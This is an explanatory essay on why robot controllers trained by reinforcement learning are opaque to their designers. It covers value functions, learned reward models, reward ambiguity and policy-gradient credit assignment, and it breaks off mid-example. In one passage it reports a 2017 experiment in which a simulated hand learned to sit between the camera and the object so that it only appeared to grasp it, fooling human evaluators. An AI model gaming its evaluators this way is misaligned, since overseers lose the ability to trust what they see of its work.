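# Why robot controllers trained by reinforcement learning are opaque to their designers

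## What a learned robot controller is, and what it means for one to be opaque

A robot controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, often hundreds of times a second. In a conventional controller, an engineer writes the rule for doing this. For a learned controller, the engineer writes a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the robot does its task well enough. In reinforcement learning, the robot or a simulated copy of it tries actions, a scoring rule assigns a score to each step, and training shifts the network towards the actions that led to high scores. The engineer then has a robot that can walk or grasp and a file containing every number in its network. The controller is opaque if the engineer still cannot say what rule the robot follows or how it will behave on an unfamiliar floor, which is often the case.

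### A controller in which every term has a purpose

The contrast is easiest to see in a machine simple enough to run on a single line of arithmetic. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Example*, a lecture from a course on signals and systems, works through the inverted pendulum: a cart on a track carries a rod hinged at its base, with a weight at the top. Left alone, the rod falls. Two-wheeled balancing robots pose much the same problem. The controller measures how far the rod tilts from vertical and how fast the tilt is changing, and sets the cart's acceleration accordingly:

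cart acceleration = K₁ × tilt + K₂ × tilt rate

K₁ and K₂ are gains, fixed numbers that the engineer chooses. The first term drives the cart back under the weight, pushing harder the further the rod leans. The second responds to the speed of the fall and damps the motion. The lecture covers each term alone. With only the tilt term, no value of K₁ works, because the rod falls if the gain is low and rocks back and forth without settling if it is high. With only the rate term, the rod still falls, but more slowly. With both terms and suitable gains, it stands.

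The designer can work out suitable gains from the physics. For small tilts, the rod's length times its angular acceleration equals g × tilt minus the cart's acceleration, where g is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 metres per second squared. Substituting the control law gives the equation of a damped spring, provided that K₁ exceeds g and K₂ is above zero. Suppose the rod is one metre long, K₁ is 13.8 and K₂ is 4. If the rod is at rest and leans by 0.1 radian (about six degrees), the gravity term is 0.98 and the cart's acceleration is 1.38, so the rod swings back up. If K₁ is only 9, the gravity term is larger and the rod falls, which the designer can predict without running the machine. The designer can also calculate when the controller must fail. If the motor cannot accelerate the cart by more than 3 metres per second squared, no gains will bring back a rod that starts at rest and leans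 by more than about 17 degrees.

A small neural network could replace the formula, taking the same two inputs, passing them through two layers of 64 units each and returning one command. It would have 4,417 adjustable numbers. It may balance the rod as well as the formula does, perhaps better at large tilts, where the small-angle approximation is inaccurate. But no single number sets the damping, which depends on all of them together. An engineer who wants more damping has no K₂ to increase and must change the training and train the network again. The engineer also has no obvious way to check for an equivalent of the condition that K₁ exceed g.

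With only two inputs the loss is modest, since the designer can compute the command at 100 tilts and 100 tilt rates and plot the resulting surface. For a walking robot with thirty sensor readings, the same table would need 10³⁰ entries even if each reading were sampled at just ten values, and a camera image has far more than thirty numbers. Much of the opacity comes from size alone. A decision tree with a million branches would be about as hard to understand, even though it consists only of yes-or-no tests.

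### States, policies and returns

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard reinforcement learning vocabulary for such systems. The state is the true condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, and an action is a command to the motors. The policy is the function that picks the action. It may return a single action or a probability for each possible one. After every action the world moves to a new state, and the reward function scores the step with a number, for example by adding points for staying upright and subtracting points for wasted energy.

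Training aims at the total over time, known as the return. With rₜ for the reward at step t, the return from that step on is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Even with γ at 0.99, if a robot acts fifty times a second, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away counts for less than one per cent as much.

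A value function estimates expected return. The state-value function estimates the return from a given state if the robot keeps following its current policy, and the action-value function estimates the return if the robot first takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. Because robots are complicated, engineers usually represent the policy, the value function or both as neural networks.

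Robots rarely have access to the full state. The observation is what their sensors report at one moment, and a problem is partially observable when the observation leaves out part of the state. For example, a single reading of the pendulum's tilt doesn't include the tilt rate. According to the lecture, feedback proportional to tilt alone cannot steady the rod, so a policy with only a tilt sensor has to keep some memory of earlier readings. The pendulum is also a closed loop, meaning that each action changes the next observation. Moving the cart changes the tilt, and the new tilt determines the next command.

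The two main ways to train a robot policy are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function and many trials. Imitation learning uses no reward and instead trains the network on demonstrations, such as recordings of a person steering the robot's arm, to reproduce the demonstrated action in each recorded situation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) notes that a policy trained this way learns only from the states and actions in the examples and may not cope with new situations. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers train most VLAs mainly on demonstrations, so a finding about the inside of a VLA does not automatically apply to reinforcement learning.

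### Three kinds of adaptive utility function

A robot's measure of success can itself change with experience, and the phrase "adaptive utility function" covers three different ways in which this happens. The most common is the value function. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Saulières describes, the estimate for taking action a in state s changes after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

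Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions available in that state, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a revised one that includes the latest reward. The update improves the estimate without changing the reward function the designer wrote.

The phrase can also refer to a reward model, a network trained on human judgements or demonstrations to supply the reward in place of a written formula. Or it can refer to a reward rule that the designers, or an automatic schedule, revise during training or operation, for example by rewarding a robot first for standing and later for standing with little energy. In both cases the score changes, so the same movement can earn different rewards at different times. The distinction matters for opacity because a designer who wrote a fixed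 reward function at least knows what the value function predicts, whereas with a learned reward model the value function predicts rewards that come from another trained network.

Decision theorists used the term "adaptive utility" first. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, credits Cyert and DeGroot, writing in the 1970s, with introducing the theory, and adds that it then received little attention. Classical decision theory assumes that a person's utility function, which measures their preferences numerically, is known and fixed. Cyert and DeGroot allowed for people who do not yet know what they like. Such a person tries an option, compares the satisfaction they expected with what they got, and updates their beliefs about their own preferences by Bayes' rule. Q-learning similarly corrects an expectation by the gap between forecast and outcome. But the older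 theory concerns people's uncertainty about their own preferences, while a table of action values has no preferences of its own and reflects only the designer's scoring rule.

### Three questions a designer may be unable to answer

Engineers who call a policy opaque may mean that they don't know which inputs mattered to an action, what the network computed from those inputs, or what the policy will do in a situation nobody has tried. For the pendulum formula, they can answer the first two questions immediately, and the third well as long as the physics holds. For a learned policy, they may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others.

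Suppose a delivery robot slows down in a corridor. It slows as before when its engineers cover the camera, but not when they cover the laser rangefinder. The engineers now know which sensor mattered, at least in this corridor, but not whether the network responds to the distance of the nearest object, how quickly that distance shrinks, or the width of the passage. Each of these would produce the same behaviour here but different behaviour in front of an open doorway or an approaching trolley, so the engineers cannot predict what the robot will do in those cases.

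A designer can sometimes predict what a controller will do without understanding how it computes its commands. The designer who tabulated the small balancing network can look up its command for nearly any tilt and tilt rate without knowing how its 4,417 numbers produce that command. With a speed limiter between the network and the motors, a designer also knows that the commanded speed will stay under a ceiling, whatever the network computes.

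Knowing the computation is also not enough to predict what the robot will do. The pendulum formula is completely readable, yet how the cart behaves on an icy track depends on friction, which the formula does not include. The policy and the physical system produce the behaviour together in a closed loop, so even with a full description of the policy, we still have to work out how the physical system responds.

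Research on explaining reinforcement learning divides along similar but not identical lines. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain: a single action, a particular sequence of actions, or the whole policy. Milani and colleagues separate explanations based on input features, training experiences and long-term behaviour, and in 2022 they judged the last group important but less studied. Explanations of long-term behaviour come closest to addressing what a policy will do next, which is probably the question a person standing near the robot cares about most. Milani and colleagues also warn about explanations that sound right but have no connection to how the policy reached its action. Such explanations can raise people's trust without answering any of the three questions.

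### Secrecy, lack of training and the opacity that remains

People outside a robotics company may not understand its controllers for reasons that have nothing to do with neural networks. The usual classification of opacity comes from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell. The philosopher John Danaher set it out in a blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016). Some opacity is intentional: a company hides its algorithm to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. Some comes from technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third kind is intrinsic. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on medical AI, calls it "cognitive mismatch" and quotes Burrell on the gap between optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

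The classification is useful because each kind of opacity has its own remedy. Danaher suggests weaker secrecy laws or independent auditors for the first kind and better public education for the second. Neither remedy resolves the third, as a factory robot arm shows. If the manufacturer publishes the policy's weights, a regulator can examine them, and if the factory trains its technicians, they can follow the code that loads those weights. But the engineers who trained the arm could already do both, and they may still be unable to explain why it lets go of certain boxes.

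Burrell was writing about classifiers such as spam filters, and Danaher is concerned with the people such systems sort and score. In robotics, the person who can't understand the system is often its designer, so the intrinsic kind of opacity matters most. Later papers classify opacity differently. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, from "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing, and adds a "deep" kind that concerns informational content. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies Burrell's approach to AI governance and adds other forms, including opacity that arises when the governed system behaves strategically. For a robot policy whose designers have all the files, Burrell's third category and the "standard" kind describe roughly the same problem.

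Danaher's view that redesigning a system to avoid opaque mechanisms is the only way to deal with intrinsic opacity now looks too strong, or at least unproven. Saulières lists 54 works that follow Danaher's approach by building a readable policy from the start, but also 34 that keep the opaque policy and fit a readable approximation to it. It is fair to question whether the approximation explains the original, and Milani and colleagues note that people still end up reading the approximation.

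### Why a robot is harder to explain than an image classifier

Many methods for explaining neural networks were first developed for classifiers, which take an image and return a label such as "cat". A classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next, but a robot's mistake changes the inputs it receives afterwards. The one-metre rod from the pendulum example, left uncorrected at a tilt of one degree, tilts more than eleven degrees within a second. A policy that responds slightly too weakly at first therefore soon receives observations that may have been rare in its training. Its actions there may not follow any pattern the engineers saw in normal operation, so an explanation that is accurate for upright balancing can be useless once the rod is falling.

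The reasons for an action may also lie well before the action itself. For example, an arm might knock over a cup because, eight seconds earlier, it gripped a jug in a way that later forced its elbow outwards. A method that highlights the important parts of the camera image at the moment of impact might pick out the cup, but it will miss the grip. At fifty actions a second, a one-minute rollout (one complete run of the policy on its task) contains 3,000 actions, and somebody has to decide which to explain. One approach, which Milani and colleagues credit to Amir and Amir, ranks states by the difference between the highest and lowest action values, because the choice of action matters where that difference is large. This is a sensible filter, but it depends on the learned value function and will pick out the wrong moments where that function's estimates are poor.

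A photograph of a cat has a correct label, against which anyone can check both the classifier and the explanation of its error. The torque at a robot's left knee at one instant of a walk has no single correct value, because many different torques, followed by suitable later ones, would keep the robot upright. The reward measures what happened but doesn't specify which action would have been best. Demonstrations do supply a target for each step, but it is only what one person happened to do. Researchers can still use classifier methods by treating the observation as the image and the policy's action as the label, as Milani and colleagues describe. Because that label is whatever the policy did, the method may help to identify what influenced the action, but engineers still have to judge by some other means whether the action was a mistake.

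## How the robot's measure of success is itself learned

In much of robotics, the score used to judge a robot's actions is itself learned, and each way of learning it hides something different from the designer.

### Values estimated from other values

A legged robot can take many steps before anything shows whether an early one was a mistake. A value function bridges the delay by forecasting the return, and the standard way to train one is temporal-difference learning. After each step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm corrects the forecast for s:

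V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

*Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023), a survey of value systems for robots, lists this update and the Q-learning update as the two in common use. Both move the old forecast towards a target that contains another forecast. In this update the target is r + γV(s′), and V(s′) is the other forecast.

Suppose a robot walks through a corridor of three states, from the first to the middle to the last, and earns a reward of 1 on leaving the last state and nothing before that. Suppose also that α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every value starts at 0. On the first pass, only the last state's value changes, to 0.5. On the second pass, the middle state's value rises to 0.225 (half of 0.9 × 0.5) and the last state's to 0.75. After three passes the values are about 0.10, 0.45 and 0.875, and with more passes they converge to 0.81, 0.9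 and 1. The effect of the reward moves back through the corridor one state per pass.

Even when the values are exactly right, they contain less information than the reward function. A designer who sees only a value of 0.81 can't tell whether it came from a reward of 1 two steps later, a reward of 0.81 on the next step, or a large reward and a penalty that partly cancel.

The values may also be wrong, and errors spread backward through the states just as rewards do. If the estimate for the last state is 0.2 too high, the middle state's target is 0.18 too high, and the first state's target eventually becomes 0.162 too high. In a table with one entry per state, further visits to the last state shrink the error, and the correction spreads to the earlier states. A neural network uses the same weights to produce every value, so an update for one state also shifts the values of others, including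 some the robot has not visited for a long time.

In bad cases the error grows. A well-known textbook example has a single weight w, which gives one state a value of w and the next state a value of 2w. There is no reward, so the correct w is 0. With α and γ as before, the step from the first state to the second changes w to w + 0.5[0.9 × 2w − w], which is 1.4w. If training keeps replaying that step and never the one that leaves the second state, ten updates take w from 1 to about 29. Engineers can damp this growth, for example by computing the targets from an older copy of the network. But they still can't tell from a low value alone whether a state is dangerous or an error has spread from elsewhere.

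Many robots use the value function only during training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, uses it to identify which actions went better than forecast and makes those actions more likely. The engineers then deploy the policy alone. The policy keeps any habits it acquired from bad forecasts, but the deployed file contains no record of those forecasts.

### Rewards learned from human comparisons

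For some tasks nobody knows how to write the reward. It is hard to think of a formula that scores a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this to train a reward model. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. A network assigns a reward to each step, and adding these up gives each clip a total, R_A or R_B. The model's probability that a person prefers clip A is

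P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

A neural network predicts rewards for two clips of the robot's behaviour, and the difference between their totals determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer one clip to the other. Equal totals give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities match the choices people made, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the predicted rewards. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

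Only differences in reward matter in this formula. Adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no prediction if the clips are equally long, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. A more serious limit is that people judge only what they can see. In another of the 2017 experiments, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The reward model had arguably worked as intended, since it predicted human approval correctly, but a designer could not have told from a high score whether the hand held the object or only appeared to from one angle.

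For real robots, recent reward models are mostly vision-language models, networks trained on images and text. Such a model takes a video of the robot's attempt and a written instruction, and returns a score for progress. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 of them on 2,831 real-robot episodes with human-verified scores from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The best, an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained for the purpose, had an average error of 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, came close at 0.691, and the worst model was off by 1.607. Errors also varied widely around these averages, and the best model's error was 1.394 points on recordings from one two-armed robot.

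Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The starting policy came from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning improved it over 6,000 steps.

| Source of reward | Average error on the benchmark | Success at moving a toy monkey | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 5% | 10% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
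| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |

A useful reward model and one that hardly helped with the monkey differ by a quarter of a point on the benchmark. Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between 80 and 90 per cent is two trials. Still, the ordering agrees with the group's simulations, in which reward accuracy and the trained policy's success had a correlation of 0.83.

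Learned reward models tend to be worse at judging failures, because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing a video of a success with a different instruction or by cutting the video short. When they left these examples out, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) went back to comparisons for the same reason. A fumbled attempt is clearly worse than a success, but it is hard to say how much progress it represents. Their model estimates progress frame by frame and also learns to pick the better of two attempts. They measured how well the final rewards ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64 in their table (0.66 in their text), against 0.50 and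 0.47 for the two RoboReward models. When they trained Robometer on progress alone, it scored 0.31.

They also used both kinds of reward to improve a VLA that had been trained on demonstrations. Its success rate on a single-stage task rose from 20 to 85 per cent with Robometer's rewards, and to 55 per cent with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

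Scores and comparisons can contradict each other even when they come from the same model. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected both from one model as training data and found that in about 20 per cent of pairs, the attempt with the higher score lost the direct comparison. To fix this, the paper keeps the comparisons and edits the scores. Suppose the comparisons rank four attempts from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are out of order, so the procedure replaces both with their mean, 2.5, which rounds to 3. This removed every reversal from the training data, but the reward model trained on the cleaned data still gave consistent scores and comparisons only 72 per cent of the time on test examples. A designer may therefore get a different answer about which of two attempts was better depending on whether the model scores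 them or compares them directly.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Infinitely many functions meet this condition, even after excluding a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any demonstration because it makes every behaviour equally good.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a large family of reward changes that leave the best route unchanged, called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for the end of the task, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a complete run, every Φ except the first cancels out, so the return changes by −Φ(start). This change is the same for every route from a given starting state, so it doesn't affect which route is best.

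In the three-state corridor, the original rewards are 0, 0 and 1. Give the middle state a Φ of 1 and the others 0. The rewards become:

- 0.9 for stepping into the middle state (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0)
- −1 for stepping from the middle to the last state (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1)
- 1 for leaving the last state, as before

The return from the first state is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1, or 0.81, the same as before. But someone reading the new rewards would probably conclude that the designer wants the robot in the middle of the corridor and doesn't want it to go further. Both conclusions are wrong, and no demonstration could correct them, because the same behaviour is best under both reward functions.

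This kind of ambiguity misleads the reader without affecting the robot, but other kinds can change what the robot does. Suppose a person always steers a delivery robot to the left of a table. They may be avoiding a rug, keeping away from a chair where somebody sits, or taking the shorter way. All three explanations fit the recordings, but they lead to different routes once somebody moves the furniture. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) notes that the method is known to produce several plausible reward functions and to misread actions that depended on something the observer did not see. Inverse methods choose among the candidates by adding assumptions, for example that people take better routes more often than worse ones. The designer then gets a single reward function, but it depends partly on those assumptions, and the function alone doesn't show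 how much.

### Rewards that an algorithm rewrites

A reward written as code should be the easiest kind to read. In *Eureka*, a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, a language model writes that code. GPT-4 receives the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and produces a batch of candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one and measures how well the policy does the task. It then returns the best candidate to GPT-4, with statistics on how each reward term behaved during training, and GPT-4 writes a new batch. The resulting rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. A successor, *DrEureka* (2024), also had the language model choose how much to vary the simulated physics, and trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball.

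An engineer can read every line of such a reward, but the reasons for its terms and weights are harder to recover. They were kept because a policy trained on them did well, and no person decided that, say, wrist speed should count three times as much as finger position. Eureka reports that many of its best rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and that a few correlated negatively but worked better than the human-written ones. Liang and colleagues add that most of these methods need exact information about the state, which a simulator has but a real robot often lacks.

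Other rewards change while the robot is learning. The survey of robot value systems describes one based on curiosity, which pushes a robot towards situations where its learning progress is greatest. One version rewards the fall in the robot's prediction error. Opening a door might earn a large reward the first few times and nothing once the robot can predict what the door does. The reward then depends on the history of the robot's predictions, so a designer cannot work it out from the door and the action alone. In other systems the reward depends on the robot's internal state. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) describes an architecture by Konidaris and Barto that adjusts the reward to balance an agent's needs for several nutrients. A designer could still follow that rule by recording the internal state along with the action.

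Bailey goes further and lets the reward function change without a designer. The creatures in the study live in a simulated world where they eat, breed and die, so the results are about software agents rather than robots. They share one policy, which PPO trains on a reward that is a weighted sum of seven terms: food, offspring, pain and four goods that they can collect or give away. Bailey's algorithm, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), adjusts every weight except the one for pain.

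Each creature inherits the weights from its mother, together with an expected total for each term at each age. When the creature becomes a mother, the algorithm compares her actual totals with the expected ones. If she has earned more from coins than expected, her offspring inherits a slightly higher coin weight and a higher expectation. If she has earned less, both go down. The weights therefore change only at birth, and the creatures that have the most offspring influence them most.

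Coins are useless in this world, but Bailey set their weight at 0.3 and trained the creatures to collect them. In the main test, the supply of coins grew steadily until collecting them left too little time for eating and breeding. With fixed weights, all 80 populations died out, including those that kept learning throughout. With RULE, 10 of 12 populations survived a fast increase in coins and 8 of 10 survived a slower one, and the average coin weight fell to 0.04 or less. When Bailey also let the creatures' bodies evolve, 9 of 12 populations survived the slower increase, but none of 12 survived the fast one.

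In another experiment, coins gave energy and raised fertility, and the weight on coins rose to the maximum of 1 in all 12 runs while the weight on food fell. When coins were mildly poisonous and their supply grew slowly, the coin weight dropped to about 0.01 and 9 of 12 populations survived. A stronger poison with a faster supply killed all 12. Bailey also introduced coins to creatures that had never encountered them and had a coin weight near zero. The weight stayed near zero when the coins were useless and rose to 1 when they were beneficial. Bailey slightly overstates the case in writing that nothing explicitly encourages the creatures to survive, since the fixed pain term includes a penalty of 1 for an early death.

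Unlike the inside of a reward network, the seven weights can be inspected at any time, but Bailey argues that they would still not reveal the goal they serve. If the weight on food rose to 1 and all the others fell, food would appear to be what matters. But the real advantage might be that a population intent on eating crowds out a rival species that would otherwise have taken its space. The weights show which behavior was advantageous to encourage, but not why, because the reason depends on the surroundings.

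### Inspecting a learned reward

The simplest way to inspect a reward model is to change one input and check whether the score changes when it should not. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept the video of a robot's attempt fixed and reworded the instruction. In one case, a model scored the same video 1 or 5 depending on whether the instruction read "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" or "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

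They repeated this with 2,390 real-robot attempts and 21,673 paraphrases. Three language models had first removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They counted how often an attempt received a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. For GPT-5.1, this happened with 15 per cent of attempts when the paraphrases only replaced words with synonyms, and with 30 per cent when they turned an action into a description of the desired result, or the reverse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the second kind of paraphrase produced a rate of 61 per cent. The smaller RoboReward model, trained specifically to score robots, stayed below 9 per cent on both kinds. Larger general-purpose models were no more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, and letting a model reason before answering did not reliably help.

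Consistent models were not always accurate. With synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on only 5 per cent of attempts, but its scores were still off by a point on average. Jeung and colleagues also tested 11 models on choosing the better of two attempts, and the more consistent models generally chose better. The larger RoboReward model was right 86 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 72 per cent and Llama 4 Scout 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The tests used recorded attempts and no robot learned from the contradictory rewards, so the damage they would do in training is still an inference.

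These tests show that wording affects the score, but they don't show what the network computes from the video. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) investigated what learned reward functions compute by using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. The reward functions they studied, all for simulated tasks, often relied on incidental features of the environment. The maps were also unreliable, and often highlighted changes in the reward that made no difference to the task.

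Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for the simplest equivalent one and plot that. In the corridor example, this could turn the confusing 0.9, −1 and 1 back into 0, 0 and 1. They found that the simplified rewards were often much easier to understand. It is much less clear how to do this for a reward that depends on video, because nobody can plot the whole function even after simplifying it.

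### Whether a trained robot pursues its reward

Researchers disagree about whether a designer who understood the reward perfectly would know what the trained robot is aiming at, or whether the robot is aiming at anything. The field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the usual view that an agent "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives" (quoted in Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*). Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against this view in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and the trained network need not represent reward at all.

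The mechanics of a simple training algorithm give Turner's argument some force. After an action a, taken on an observation o and followed by a return G, the algorithm changes the network's weights θ like this:

θ ← θ + αG ∇log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action, and the last factor is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. The return only sets the size of the change. If a robot turns left and a return of 2 follows, the update makes left turns on that observation more likely, and it changes the weights twice as much as a return of 1 would. The policy usually receives observations but no reward, so engineers can stop computing the reward once training ends, and the robot will walk as before.

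It is still reasonable to say that a trained robot tries to increase reward. Training weakens any rule that stops earning reward, so a robot trained in enough different situations may behave as though it were aiming at reward, whatever its network represents. Some robots also compute reward while they run. A planner that uses a reward model, as some driving systems do, predicts the results of several actions and picks the one with the highest score. "Trying to increase reward" describes this almost literally. The search also tends to find actions that the reward model overrates.

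Bailey's creatures offer a small piece of evidence. Under the fixed reward function, they would have earned more reward in total by collecting fewer coins, because they would have eaten more, bred more and avoided the penalty for early death. The populations that kept learning died out before discovering this. Their behaviour looks like a habit built by earlier rewards. However, Sutton and Barto distinguish between trying to maximise reward and succeeding, so they could say the creatures tried and failed.

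Abel and colleagues mainly study the related question of whether reward can express every goal. For a reward function to capture someone's preferences, those preferences must satisfy five axioms. One requires a definite ranking of any two outcomes. A designer who has no settled view on how many seconds of delay are as bad as a scratched table must still choose a number. This limits what designers can write down, even if every robot pursues its reward faithfully.

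The dispute matters because it affects how much engineers can learn about a robot from reading its reward function. If a planner scores its options as it runs, the reward function is part of the explanation of each action. If a policy network only maps observations to motor commands, Turner's account seems closer to what the machine does, and the reward is better evidence of how the policy came about than of what it computes. Suppose training rewards a warehouse arm whenever a scanner beeps, and the scanner beeps whenever a parcel lands on the shelf. A policy that responds to the shelf, one that responds to the scanner and one that repeats a fixed sweep of the arm will all get the same return. The engineers would have to move the scanner or the shelf and watch the arm to find out which policy it has learned.

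## How trial and error produces rules nobody wrote

The warehouse arm could learn to respond to the shelf, respond to the scanner or repeat a fixed sweep. Which one it learns depends on the training, not just the reward function. Engineers can record every movement a robot tries during training and every score it earns, but those records don't contain the rule it ends up following.

### One training run of a walking robot

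In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Their simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once on a single graphics processor, and all the copies share one policy. At every step, the policy receives observations from each copy, including the speed and rotation of its body, the direction of gravity, the positions and speeds of its joints, its previous action and 108 measurements of the surrounding terrain. The policy returns a target position for each joint, and a simple conventional controller converts the targets into motor torques.

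During training, a policy of this kind usually produces a bell curve of possible targets for each joint, and the algorithm draws one at random. Two copies in the same position therefore try slightly different movements. The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main ones reward following the commanded speed and direction. Others penalise high torques, sudden joint movements and collisions, and one rewards longer steps. No term specifies the order in which the legs should move.

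After a short stretch of walking, the algorithm pools the experience of all the copies and updates the network's weights. Rudin and colleagues found that the robot learned less well when each copy contributed fewer than 25 consecutive steps, or half a second. At 25 steps each, 4,000 copies produce a batch of 100,000 steps, and the 1,500 updates of a full run use 150 million, or about 35 days of walking for a single robot. Training took under 20 minutes for rough terrain and under four for flat ground, and the policies also worked on the real robot.

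### What each update strengthens

The updates follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected return fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ Aₜ ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ)]

J(θ) is the expected return with weights θ, and E is an average over many rollouts. This update uses the advantage Aₜ instead of the return used in the previous section's simpler update. The advantage is the return that followed the action minus the value function's forecast. Subtracting the forecast makes the updates less erratic without changing their average direction, and actions that turn out worse than forecast become less likely.

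Suppose the policy's bell curve for one knee has a mean of 0.30 radian and a standard deviation of 0.10. One copy of the robot draws 0.38 and then does 0.5 better than forecast. For a bell curve, the gradient with respect to the mean is the distance from the mean divided by the squared standard deviation, here 0.08 / 0.01, or 8. With a step size of 0.001, the mean rises by 0.001 × 0.5 × 8, or 0.004 radian. If the robot had done 0.5 worse than forecast, the mean would have fallen by the same amount. In a real network, thousands of shared weights produce the mean, so the update also shifts the robot's commands in other situations.

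The calculation does not account for why 0.38 worked. The knee may have cleared the edge of a stair, or another leg may have produced the good result. Over 100,000 samples, accidents that precede bad results as often as good ones mostly cancel out. The algorithm strengthens whatever tends to precede good results, whether or not it caused them. It then discards the batch and keeps only the new weights. An engineer who saved all 150 million steps would have the evidence that shaped the policy, but would still have to work out what rule the training produced.

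The credit can be even coarser. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give a whole attempt a score of 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. They calculate the attempt's advantage by subtracting the mean score of its group and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight attempts succeed, every action in those three gets an advantage of 1.29, including any bump against the table on the way to a successful grasp, and every action in the other five gets −0.77.

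PPO, which Rudin and colleagues used, limits how far the policy can profitably move on one batch. The batch describes what happened under the old policy, so a large change based on it can make the robot worse. PPO computes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where the clip function replaces any ρ outside the two limits with the nearest limit. Take an ε of 0.2 and an action that had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability to 0.12 improves the score, but raising it further brings no extra gain. If the advantage is negative, there is no gain from going below 0.08. The algorithm can therefore reuse a batch several times with less risk of ruining the policy. PPO makes learning steadier, but it works with the same advantages as before and adds no information about why an action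 succeeded.

### The dock and the lit sign

Suppose a robot learns to reach a charging dock that usually stands beside a lit sign. Policy A steers by the dock and policy B by the sign's light. Policy B fails in the about 2 per cent of training rooms where the sign is somewhere else. If policy A reaches the dock in 90 per cent of all rollouts, policy B reaches it in about 88 per cent.

It takes a lot of experience to detect this difference. With n rollouts of each policy, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

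√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / n] = √(0.1956 / n)

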